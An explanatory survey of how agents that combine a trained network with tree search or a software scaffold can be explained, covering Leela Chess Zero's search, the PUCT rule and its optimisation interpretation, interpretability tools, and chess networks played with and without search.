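# Explaining agents that combine a learned network with search or scaffolding

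## Agents built from a network and a surrounding program

Many AI agents combine a trained neural network with an ordinary computer program that repeatedly runs the network and uses its output. The network might turn a chess position into a probability for each legal move, or turn text into a continuation. Neural chess engines are built this way, as are coding assistants that edit files and run tests on a user's machine. Below, *network* means the trained part, *controller* means the program around it, and *agent* means the two together. The controller of a language-model agent is also called a *scaffold* or, in many papers, a *harness*.

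The network alone and the whole agent can choose different actions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, pairs a network with a tree search, a program that explores possible continuations of the game. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) gave it a position in which White can force checkmate in two by sacrificing the queen on g8, where Black captures it, and then mating with a knight on f7. The network alone would play the knight move a turn too early, giving it a probability of 60.69% and the queen sacrifice only 15.96%. The search switched the agent's choice to the queen sacrifice after examining 11 positions and had found the mate after 15, in under a millisecond.

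Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, mostly examines the network by itself. A complete account of why this network favours the knight would still not explain the move on the board. Sometimes, though, the network's first guess goes far towards explaining the agent's mistake. In another of Zhou and Riis's positions, White has a forced mate in five, but the network gave the winning first move 16.5% and a pointless check 35.9%, and the search had still not found the mate after examining more than a million positions.

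The queen sacrifice is one of many such cases. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles that a later Leela network gets wrong on its own. The engine found the right first move in 53.7% of them when it searched eight positions per puzzle, and in 99.1% when it searched 2,048.

### The common pattern

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a language agent's controller as three procedures: C builds the network's input, U carries out the resulting action and updates the stored state, and T determines when to stop. The definition also applies well outside medicine. In each cycle, the controller uses its stored state *s* to compute an input C(*s*), the network returns an answer *y*, and the controller computes a new state U(*s*, *y*). The cycle repeats until T ends it.

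In tree search, the stored state is a tree of positions. The controller moves down the tree to a position it has not yet evaluated and runs the network on it once. The network returns a policy prior, which *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens to a first glance at the board, and a value estimate, which predicts how the game will end. The controller averages the value into every position along the path, then starts again from the top, choosing each step down with a formula that combines values, priors and visit counts. When the search budget runs out, it plays the most visited move. Some evaluations don't use the network. Leela's search, as Sandmann and colleagues describe, scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by the rules of chess, so the certainty of a checkmate it reaches comes from hand-written code.

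Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of the loop. The controller sends the network the same input *n* times, a selector scores the answers, and the controller keeps the one with the highest score. No answer feeds into the next input. The selector may be a set of software tests, a vote among the answers, or a second neural network. If it is a second network, the agent has two opaque parts instead of one.

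A tool-using language agent does more in each cycle. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the goal, the tool descriptions and the history so far. The network then writes text, which may include a request to run a tool. The scaffold parses the request, checks permissions, runs the tool and adds the result to the history. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the network's output and the executed action as separate variables, because one output can lead to several actions or to none. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites and gave it a list of the actions each page allowed. Of its 2,071 proposed actions, 32.6% were not on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it proposed typing into a search box that the page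 did not have. The scaffold determines what happens next, and might reject the proposal, ask again or end the run.

### One part opaque, the other readable

Developers design the training process that produces the network's parameters, but nobody writes the network's method for choosing a move or a tool. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown, not built. Every parameter can be inspected, but the parameters come with no description of what they do.

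People wrote the controller, and anyone with the source code can read it. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the controller code of eleven coding agents. It reports that the scaffold of Anthropic's Claude Code enforces a sequence of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, whereas OpenAI's Codex originally let the network organise the work and has since added some prescribed structure. The scaffold's code may therefore explain why an agent did research before it edited a file.

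Reading the scaffold's code only partly explains what an agent does. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports an analysis of Claude Code that classed about 1.6% of the codebase as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as operational machinery. These figures measure the amount of code rather than its influence, since a single call to the network can determine the course of a whole run. Most branches in a scaffold also depend on what the network returns, so the code shows which paths are possible but not which one a run took. The boundary between network and scaffold is also less clear when the scaffold calls the network for its own housekeeping, such as summarising a long history before the next turn.

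### What an explanation has to do

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes a related requirement from the philosophy of science, that a mechanistic explanation should identify the components responsible for a phenomenon and so make clear how to change it.

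Both demands also apply to explanations of agents. "Leela gave up the queen because its search found a mate behind the sacrifice" meets them. It predicts that Leela will play the knight if someone limits the search to a handful of positions, and it identifies the search as the part to alter. But a description can match every output and still be wrong about the steps, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term *explanatory faithfulness* for explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's own. This is easy to check for the controller, which can log its steps as it runs, but hard to check for the network.

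The same researchers require explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for causal mechanisms inside networks, to be "model-level". Their follow-up, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), specifies that an explanation should concern the network and not the sampling method or other properties of the system around it. This division of labour is reasonable, but it excludes tree searches and scaffolds from the field by definition. The field could therefore succeed completely without explaining the queen sacrifice.

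What needs explaining also depends on whether the question is about the network, the agent or the training. On Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, an explanation of the network's output has to account for an error, since the median probability it gave the right move was 0.159. With a large enough search, the agent finds the right move, so an explanation of its decision has no error to account for. An explanation of why training produced such an agent must cover why the network errs even though its training objective would have favored the right move. Leela's training pushes the network to match the visit counts of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. Positions like these most likely never came up in training, and the researchers attribute the error to habits that worked well on the positions that did.

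For language agents, the phrase "the agent's decision" is ambiguous. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent succeeds or fails over a trajectory, the full sequence of its observations, outputs and actions. The reason it called a tool at step 12 may be quite different from the reason the run failed.

### Tools for looking inside a network

In a forward pass, which is one run of a network from input to output, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The tools that recur in later sections either read or change these activations.

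A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Aghzal and colleagues trained one to predict whether the network's next action would be missing from the page's list, before the network had written any text. The probe scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

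The logit lens shows a network's provisional answer at an intermediate layer by feeding that layer's activations directly into the part of the network that produces the output. Sandmann and colleagues used it to choose their 8,648 puzzles, selecting those where some intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not.

Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measuring how much performance drops. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed a single number that controls how information passes from one square of the board to another, and the probability of the right move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Such a drop shows that the component matters but not what it does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) includes this caution in its definition of ablation.

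Activation patching uses two runs on inputs that differ in a controlled way, such as a chess position and the same position with one piece missing. The researcher copies activations from one run into the other and checks how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying activations from the intact run into the corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the intact run's original activations are necessary for it. The results can disagree when a network has two routes to the same answer, since either route may be sufficient without being necessary.

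Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards or away from some property. When Aghzal and colleagues steered along the direction their probe had found, they corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features", each of which, researchers hope, a person can name. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders reached networks with billions of parameters in mid-2024. The dictionary reflects the autoencoder's training data, which may contain few agent runs. Aghzal and colleagues tried ready-made autoencoders and found no interpretable features behind the invented actions.

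### Two tests

A substitution test changes or removes one part of an agent, holds the rest fixed, and measures what changes. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) removed the search from AlphaZero and drew moves directly from its policy prior, and performance dropped considerably. *MedicalHarness* swaps scaffolds while keeping the tasks, network, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds the same. But each scaffold combines prompts, tool formats and retry rules, so a difference in scores can be attributed only to the combination.

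Such a test can show how much a part matters on the tasks tested, but not how the part works. If a scaffold helps one network and hinders another, the size of the effect also doesn't measure that part's share of the credit. Variance decomposition is meant to handle this by splitting scores into separate and joint contributions.

An internal intervention alters a network's activations by patching, ablation or steering. It can show what the network's output depends on, but the effect may not reach the agent's action. Sandmann and colleagues rebuilt Leela so that its policy prior came from the second-to-last layer instead of the last. With a search of one position, where the engine plays the prior's top move, the share of the 8,648 puzzles solved rose from zero to 43.7%. With a search of 2,048 positions, the same change made almost no difference to what the agent played, and the share solved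 rose only from 99.1% to 99.3%.

Language agents pose a further difficulty for internal intervention, because patching needs two runs that differ in only one respect, and each action lengthens the history and changes the web page. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by deleting the chosen action from the list of actions. Only 38% of the altered inputs led the agent to invent an action, and the paired runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

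### Where the decision might lie

One possible answer is that the network decides. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which the language model does all the reasoning and the scaffold does not override it. Someone could read the queen sacrifice this way too. The network's value estimate gave White a 79.4% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 36.2% after the knight move, so one of the network's own outputs already rated the better move higher, and the search only had to select it. On this view, explaining the agent means explaining the network over many calls.

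*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) attributes the decision to the controller, arguing that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. The chess case can also be read this way, because the same network yields the knight move when one position is searched and the queen move when fifteen are, and the two runs differ only in the controller.

A decision may also result from the interaction between the network and the surrounding program. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a benchmark score cannot be attributed to the network's weights alone when a redesigned interface changes what the same kind of model can do. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of software issues that found failures that occur only when a particular tendency of the network combines with a particular way of parsing its output or handling its context.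 Leela's missed mate in five would be an example of such an interaction. Zhou and Riis note that the exhaustive search of conventional chess engines would typically find such a mate almost at once, and a prior that favoured the winning move would probably have led Leela's own search to it.

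## How tree search chooses a move, and what its record explains

Leela's search quickly corrected the network on the queen sacrifice but missed the mate in five. A short formula guides such searches by setting how much the network's prior for a move counts relative to the values the search finds after that move. The formula therefore also determines whether the prior or the later search explains the move played.

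Leela's search follows the form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described for AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero judges the position with its network instead.

### One simulation, step by step

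The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each edge is a move, with the current position at the root. Each edge stores the network's prior P for the move, the number of times N the search has passed through it, and the average value Q of the positions evaluated beyond it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe these statistics in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their paper on AlphaZero's predecessor. A simulation is one trip down the tree and back up.

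A simulation begins with selection. At the root, the search scores every legal move and follows the one with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree. The scoring rule is called PUCT:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here *s* is a position and *a* is a legal move in it. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken that move, and N(s) is the total over all moves from *s*. The programmer sets the constant *c*. The second half of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It drops each time the search takes the move and slowly rises while the search takes other moves. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) says that the rule at first tends to select moves with a high prior and a low visit count, and in the long run moves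 with a high value.

For example, suppose *c* is 1.25 and there are two legal moves. The first has a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.4, and the second has a prior of 0.1 and an average value of 0.6. After four simulations, three through the first move and one through the second, the first move scores 0.96 and the second 0.73, so the next simulation takes the first move. After 100 simulations split evenly, the first scores 0.621 and the second 0.625, so the next simulation takes the second.

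When selection reaches a new position, the search adds it to the tree and gets its priors and value estimate from the network, or the actual result if the game is over. The new edges start with no visits and a placeholder value.

In the last step, called backup, the search averages the new value into every edge on its path and adds one to each edge's visit count. It flips the value's sign at alternate levels because a position that is good for White is bad for Black.

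Averaging is an unusual choice for chess. Conventional engines such as Stockfish use minimax, which gives a position the value of its best continuation and ignores the rest. Silver and colleagues argue that a network's errors tend to cancel in an average over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error up to the root. The argument holds only if the errors are fairly independent. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that we can't assume a neural network's errors are independent or its evaluations unbiased, although searches of this kind work very well in practice. If a network misjudges a whole type of position, the leaves of a subtree may all share the mistake, and the average will preserve it.

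During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and drew each move in proportion to its visits at the root. It also added random noise to the root priors so that the search would try moves to which the network gave low probability. In matches, it played the move with the most visits.

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Prior P of each move | The network, in one forward pass per position |
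| Value of a newly reached position | The network, or the rules if the game is over |
| Visit counts N | The search alone |
| Average values Q | The search, which averages the values found below each move |
| Legal moves and the positions they lead to | The rules of the game |
| Constant *c* and number of simulations | The programmer |

Tree search chooses a move by the visit counts at the root. These counts summarise hundreds of forward passes on different positions, so they do not appear in any single pass. Some of those passes may date from an earlier turn. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* describes how AlphaZero's search keeps the part of the tree below the move played and continues from it on the next turn.

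### What the visit counts approximate

The PUCT formula is published, but for some years nobody had a good account of what its visit counts represented. An older rule, UCT, has no prior and has been proven to converge to the best move. PUCT, AlphaZero's version, adds the prior and changes how fast the bonus decays. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that a complete derivation never appeared and that researchers generally assume its designers found it by experiment.

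Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied an interpretation afterwards. They showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all ways *y* of dividing probability between the legal moves, the solution π is the one that maximises

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from *y*, using the search's current averages q. Taken alone, it would put all the probability on the move with the highest value. The second term is a penalty for departing from the prior. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when *y* equals the prior and grows without limit as *y* takes all the probability away from a move that the prior allows. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two terms:

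λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

N is the number of simulations through the position and |A| the number of legal moves. For large N, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the search halves the weight of the prior. The solution is

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is a number, larger than every q(a), that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The easiest derivation is in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026). If we ignore the "1 +" in the PUCT formula and write π(a) for a move's share of the visits, the move's score becomes q(a) + λ · P(a)/π(a), with λ close to c/√N. Setting every move's score equal to α and solving for π(a) gives the formula above. PUCT always takes the move with the highest score, which lowers that move's bonus, so the search keeps pushing the scores towards equality and the visit shares towards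 this solution.

Grill and colleagues proved a more exact version. PUCT never selects a move whose share of visits, counting one extra visit for every move, already exceeds its target share under π. If the targets stayed fixed, no move's share could end up further from its target than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 30 legal moves (|A|) and 800 simulations (N), that is 3.5 percentage points. In a real search the targets change, because every backup changes the averages, so this bound describes an ideal case.

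Grill and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on how good the approximation is. They used a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that uses the same kind of search but learns its own substitute for the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). They replaced the visit counts with the exact solution wherever the agent used them to act, steer the search or train the network. In the video game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the modified agent did much better than the original at five simulations per move, but the two had comparable scores from about 24 simulations upwards, and the modified agent was only marginally better at 50. Visit counts are whole numbers, so five visits cannot express a fine-grained policy. One would therefore expect this pattern if visit counts approximate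 the exact solution but need enough simulations to do so well.

Weichart has since reversed this reasoning, deriving new selection rules from an optimisation problem. Rules that also account for how widely a move's values vary matched or outperformed PUCT on a range of benchmarks without extra computation. Because the optimisation interpretation led to better formulas, it is probably more than a redescription of the old one.

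Oren and colleagues note, however, that choosing moves in proportion to visit counts does not guarantee an improvement on the network's own policy. And because the objective includes the search's value estimates, a policy can score better on it and still be worse in the actual game.

### A worked example

In this example, the two moves from before have priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and fixed values of 0.4 and 0.6. The network favours the first move, but the second has the higher value in the search. The constant *c* is again assumed to be 1.25, because Grill and colleagues describe it only as a numerical constant.

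After one simulation λ is 1.25 × 1/3, or about 0.42. The value of α that makes the probabilities add up to one is 0.85. The first move then gets 0.417 × 0.9 / (0.85 − 0.4), which is 0.83, and the second gets 0.417 × 0.1 / (0.85 − 0.6), which is 0.17. The same calculation for larger searches gives:

| Simulations | λ | First move (prior 0.9, value 0.4) | Second move (prior 0.1, value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
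| 1 | 0.42 | 83% | 17% |
| 25 | 0.23 | 73% | 27% |
| 96 | 0.12 | 50% | 50% |
| 625 | 0.05 | 22% | 78% |

These are exact solutions, which the visit counts only approximate. After one simulation, for instance, one move has one visit and the other has none. But from about the hundredth simulation onwards, the second move should have the most visits, and the agent would play it.

Two moves draw level when λ equals the difference in their values divided by twice the difference in their priors, here 0.2 / 1.6. If the second move were better by only 0.1, they would draw level at about 396 simulations instead of 96, so halving the advantage roughly quadruples the search needed to overcome the same prior. This helps explain how quickly Leela found the queen sacrifice, where the network's own value estimates for the two moves differed by more than 40 percentage points.

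### Which part explains the move

Two substitution tests on this example show how the explanation changes with the size of the search. With 25 simulations, the agent plays the first move, and the network's prior explains that choice. Replacing the prior with an even one, 0.5 for each move, makes the agent switch to the second move. Making the two values equal instead doesn't change its choice, because with equal values the solution is the prior, whatever λ is.

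With 625 simulations, the results reverse. The agent plays the second move. Making the prior even doesn't change that choice, but making the values equal returns the agent to the first move, so the values now explain the choice. Someone explaining an engine's move therefore needs to know how many simulations the search ran before deciding which output of the network to study.

The example holds the values fixed, but in real searches they change, because a move's average depends on where the search goes after it. A toy game by Frankston and Howard illustrates this. One player chooses left or right. Left ends the game with a score of 1. Right leads to a second choice, where left scores −3 and right scores 2. A player who picks at random at the second choice would average −0.5, so going left at the start looks better. Frankston and Howard's search method is a faster relative of AlphaZero's that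 solves for π at every position. With an even prior and about a thousand simulations, it puts 99.6% of the probability on the better option at the second choice. This raises the value of going right at the start to almost 2, and the search chooses it with 98.4% probability. What the search found at the second choice therefore explains its first move.

For the same reason, the prior always has some influence. A search of 625 simulations at the root may visit a position six moves deep only twice, and there λ is still large and the network's priors determine which replies the search explores. Grill and colleagues found a sign of this in the Ms Pacman experiment, where most of the remaining gain at 50 simulations per move came from using the exact solution inside the search. They suggest that this may be because deeper positions receive fewer simulations.

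Leela's missed mate in five looks like a case of this kind. The winning first move had a prior of 16.5%. With *c* at 1.25, a million simulations and a value 0.2 below the leading move's, the formula would still give that move about a thousand simulations. Leela's actual settings may differ, but a prior of that size does not prevent so large a search from exploring a move. The search more likely missed the mate because the later moves needed to complete it had low priors or misleading values.

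A very low prior can keep the search from ever trying a move. In Frankston and Howard's pseudocode for the AlphaZero search, an untried move starts with a value of 0. Suppose the leading move has a value of 0.2 and nearly all the visits, and another move has a prior of one in a thousand. The search will not try that other move until it has run about 27,500 simulations. A search of 800 simulations would produce no evidence about it, so the full explanation of why the agent did not play it is that the network gave it a low prior.

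### Explanations written from the search record

A program can save the whole tree, which lets a researcher list the positions that did most to raise or lower a move's Q. Q is an average, so each evaluated position's exact contribution is its value divided by the number of visits. Single-threaded search is also repeatable because the selection rule and the network are deterministic. A researcher can therefore change one value, run the search again and attribute any difference to that change. Oren and colleagues generated 20,000 starting positions for each board game because their agents would otherwise have played identical games every time.

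Many parallel engines temporarily record an unfinished visit as a loss to keep several processors from following the same path at once. As a result, some visits in the record go to moves that the search tried only because other processors were already exploring a better one.

The raw record is too big to read, so several groups have built programs that turn it into text. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Ludii, a system that contains more than 1,400 board games. The agent has no game-specific knowledge and judges positions by simulated play. A set of rules picks out the notable statistics and compares the chosen move with the other moves available in the same position. Fixed templates then turn the results into sentences.

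Much of the information useful for explanations comes from optional additions to the search. One addition tracks the best and worst results still possible after each move, which lets the program report a proven win. In one position from the game Breakthrough, it reports that the chosen move forces a win in two turns. Another addition records each move's average result across all positions. In a second Breakthrough position, the program reports that the chosen move is 13.3% more likely to win than the next best, although three other moves have better averages overall. A learner can infer that something about this position makes the move good.

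A position from Gomoku, the five-in-a-row game, shows the weaknesses. The program estimates a 54.91% chance of winning for the chosen move and adds that 95 other moves have higher estimates, the best of them 45.09 points higher, which would make it a certain win. The explanation also describes the position as balanced while listing 89 of the 221 legal moves as highly likely wins. The search had run 4,671 simulations and spent 1,111 of them on the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others, and one of the listed moves had only five. The near-certain wins are probably due to chance in small samples. The program attributes the choice to a second statistic that steered the search, which is correct but incomplete, and a reader who trusts the percentages will conclude that the agent blundered.

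Kowalski and colleagues demonstrate the system on six example positions and have not tested it with users. They describe its sentences as repetitive and too technical.

A language model can make the text more flexible and let users ask their own questions. Earlier systems translated each question into formal logic and checked it against the tree. This ties the answer firmly to the evidence, but experts have to write the logical vocabulary by hand and revise it whenever the task changes. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) omits the formal logic. Its language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the position, move or sequence a question refers to. A rule-based check with a human in the loop then determines whether the saved tree contains enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant position,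 and the language model writes an answer from the resulting statistics.

The researchers tested it on 21 handmade questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. The model identified the right position in 20 cases and the right action in 15. The check for sufficient evidence was correct every time. They assessed the answers by checking for key items, such as the agent's action and the relevant risk figures, and 15 of the 21 answers contained all of them. They did not evaluate the extra simulations separately or ask users whether the explanations helped.

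An answer can mention the right items and still misreport them. Lu and colleagues print a sample answer from the model about why the agent went left. According to the answer, the agent rejected "down" because of its high risk, 34.1%. A few lines later, the answer lists the risk as 78.4% for "down" and 58.4% for "left". If the first figure were right, "down" would have been safer than "left". The answer also omits one of the available actions without comment. The search tree may well have been accurate, but the answer does not report it faithfully.

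Running more simulations to answer a user's question can produce evidence that the agent did not have when it acted. Suppose a user asks why the agent did not go up, and the search had run few simulations of that move. The extra simulations might show that going up was dangerous, but the agent passed over the move because of how its selection rule had allocated simulations. The user can judge from the expanded tree whether the choice was sound, but needs the original tree to learn why the agent made it.

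*M2-PALE* (Qian, Zhao and Miller, 2026) looks for patterns across many games. Its agent plays a reduced form of checkers with three pieces a side, and combines MCTS with a shallow minimax search that it runs during the simulated games. The researchers recorded 100 games for each side and applied process mining, a set of techniques that companies use to reconstruct workflows from event logs. This produced a diagram of which moves tend to follow which. They then gave the diagram to GPT-5 and asked it to explain why the agent recommended one action and dismissed another, and what the agent is likely to do later.

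The test measured replay fitness, the extent to which a diagram can reproduce the recorded games. One mining algorithm, Inductive Miner, reached a perfect score in every setting, while the scores of an older one, Alpha Miner, ranged from perfect to about 0.1. Perfect fitness is a weak result by itself, because a diagram that permitted every possible sequence of moves would also achieve it. Such a diagram would score poorly on precision, which penalises behaviour that never occurred, but Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compute it. They also did not test whether GPT-5's explanations were correct or helped anyone.

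The choice of data matters more. The log records each move the agent played as a piece, a direction and a reward, along with the opponent's previous move. It leaves out the search tree, visit counts and rejected alternatives. Such a log can reveal habits, like a tendency to answer one kind of advance with another. It doesn't show why the search rejected a particular move, so GPT-5's answer to that question has to come from somewhere else.

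### Where the record stops

If a search tree is complete and accurately summarised, a reader can use it to trace a move to the positions that favoured it. When the line of play to such a position ends in checkmate, the explanation is complete, because the rules of chess supply the final value. Most lines end earlier, at a position that the network scored. In AlphaZero and Leela, that score is a single number from one forward pass, and the tree doesn't record how the network computed it. The Ludii agent has no network and instead scores positions using simulated games, which someone could in principle replay.

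This affects even the queen sacrifice. Leela switched to it a few positions before finding the forced mate, so the switch seems to have come from the network's value estimates and not from a proven win. The record can show that the network rated White's chances highly after the sacrifice, but not whether that rating was based on the trapped king, the open lines around it, or something that favored the right move by coincidence.

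MuZero's search record explains even less than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero applies the rules to produce each new position in its tree, but MuZero searches over lists of numbers, called hidden states, that its network produces in place of positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained these hidden states only to predict policies, values and rewards, and state that they have "no semantics of environment state attached". A chess player could replay a line of moves from MuZero's search on a board, but the final hidden state need not represent the position the player would see.

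## How well game agents play without search, or with search trained into the network

Most of the scores at the ends of a search tree come from the network, so a good enough network might not need the tree. Researchers test this by letting the network choose moves without search and comparing its strength with that of the full agent. They usually report the difference in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead.

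### Removing the search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, is an early and extreme example. In 2017, Silver and colleagues gave it five seconds per move, and it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, always playing the move with the highest prior, reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in every 200,000 games against the full agent. That figure is inferred from ratings that depend on games against programs of intermediate strength, and no direct match could confirm it.

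The network was still a strong player. It was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that ran a search on 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion in 2015.

The agent's rating can't be divided into 2,130 points from search and the rest from the network, because the effect of each part depends on the other. Silver and colleagues also kept the search and changed the network, training four designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of layer added over 600 points, and using one network for both priors and values instead of two added about 600 more. Together, these changes raised the rating by some 1,200 points under the same search algorithm. Part of the second gain came from speed, since a faster network lets the search examine more positions in five seconds.

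The network had also learned its priors by imitating the search's visit counts. Switching the search off after training leaves that influence in place.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared the chess agents AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. Each pair of agents played 400 tournament games, and the agents also attempted 10,000 puzzles.

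| Agent | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy prior only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value estimate only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy prior only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value estimate only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

Versions without search would score between 2% and 7% against the same engine with search. But Leela's value estimate alone comes within 52 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. A better network can add nearly as much playing strength as search adds to a weaker one.

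"Without search" is a loose description of the value-only players. A value network scores one position at a time, so to choose a move, a program must try each legal move and score the resulting position. Ruoss and colleagues count this as playing without search, but *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* calls it a search of depth one. Scoring the result of every legal move may account for some of the value-only players' lead over the policy-only players.

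### Training a network to predict the result of a search

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network could learn to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds searching each legal move and estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move.

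The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2299 in the tournament and solved 95.4% of the puzzles. In fast games against people on Lichess, its rating was 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data and almost every full game soon reaches a new position.

The transformer played worse than its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move. At that rating difference, the transformer's expected score against Stockfish is about 9%. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation, meaning training a network to reproduce the search's results exactly, had not been achieved, and they don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. Going from 9 million parameters to 136 million added 234 rating points, but doubling the size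 from there added only 40.

They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. A network could in principle carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, so more layers might allow a longer search. Puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. This result doesn't settle whether the network searches internally, because the deeper networks also had narrower layers.

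The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations, but its tournament rating was 171 points lower. Testing on puzzles alone would therefore have missed much of the difference that search makes.

The transformer also relied on ordinary code. For each move, a program ran it on every legal option, about 30 on average, and picked the best. Other code checked for threefold repetition, which draws the game, because the network's input left out earlier positions. In won games, the network gave many winning moves the same top score and could switch among them without ever delivering checkmate. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore ran Stockfish and, if Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, played the move Stockfish rated highest. Explaining how this "searchless" agent finished a won game may therefore require looking at Stockfish's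 search.

### The same language model with search outside and inside

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compared search in code with search in a network more directly. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used the same language model alone, inside MCTS, and after further training to write out a search tree in its output.

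The model, called MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and learned only from text about board games, so it cannot hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position, a list of legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and the best move. For chess, the estimates it was trained on came from Stockfish. For each move, MAV assigns a probability to each of 64 ranges of winning chance. A program can use the most likely range, which Schultz and colleagues call max scoring, or average over all 64, which they call mean scoring. When two moves will both probably lead to a draw, averaging can show which one has the better chance of winning.

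MAV reached an estimated chess rating of 2923 with mean scoring and no search. Adding MCTS raised this to 2988 with 100 simulations, 3131 with 500 and 3209 with 2,000. The total gain of 286 points gives MAV with 2,000 simulations an expected score of 84% against MAV without search. The gap was 340 points, or an expected score of 88%, on the tournament's own scale, before the researchers converted it to match published engine ratings.

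The published ratings come from fast games, while a search of 2,000 simulations took MAV about 12 minutes per move. Schultz and colleagues warn that the agent could not play at the speed its rating implies. The comparison between MAV with and without search doesn't depend on the conversion to those ratings.

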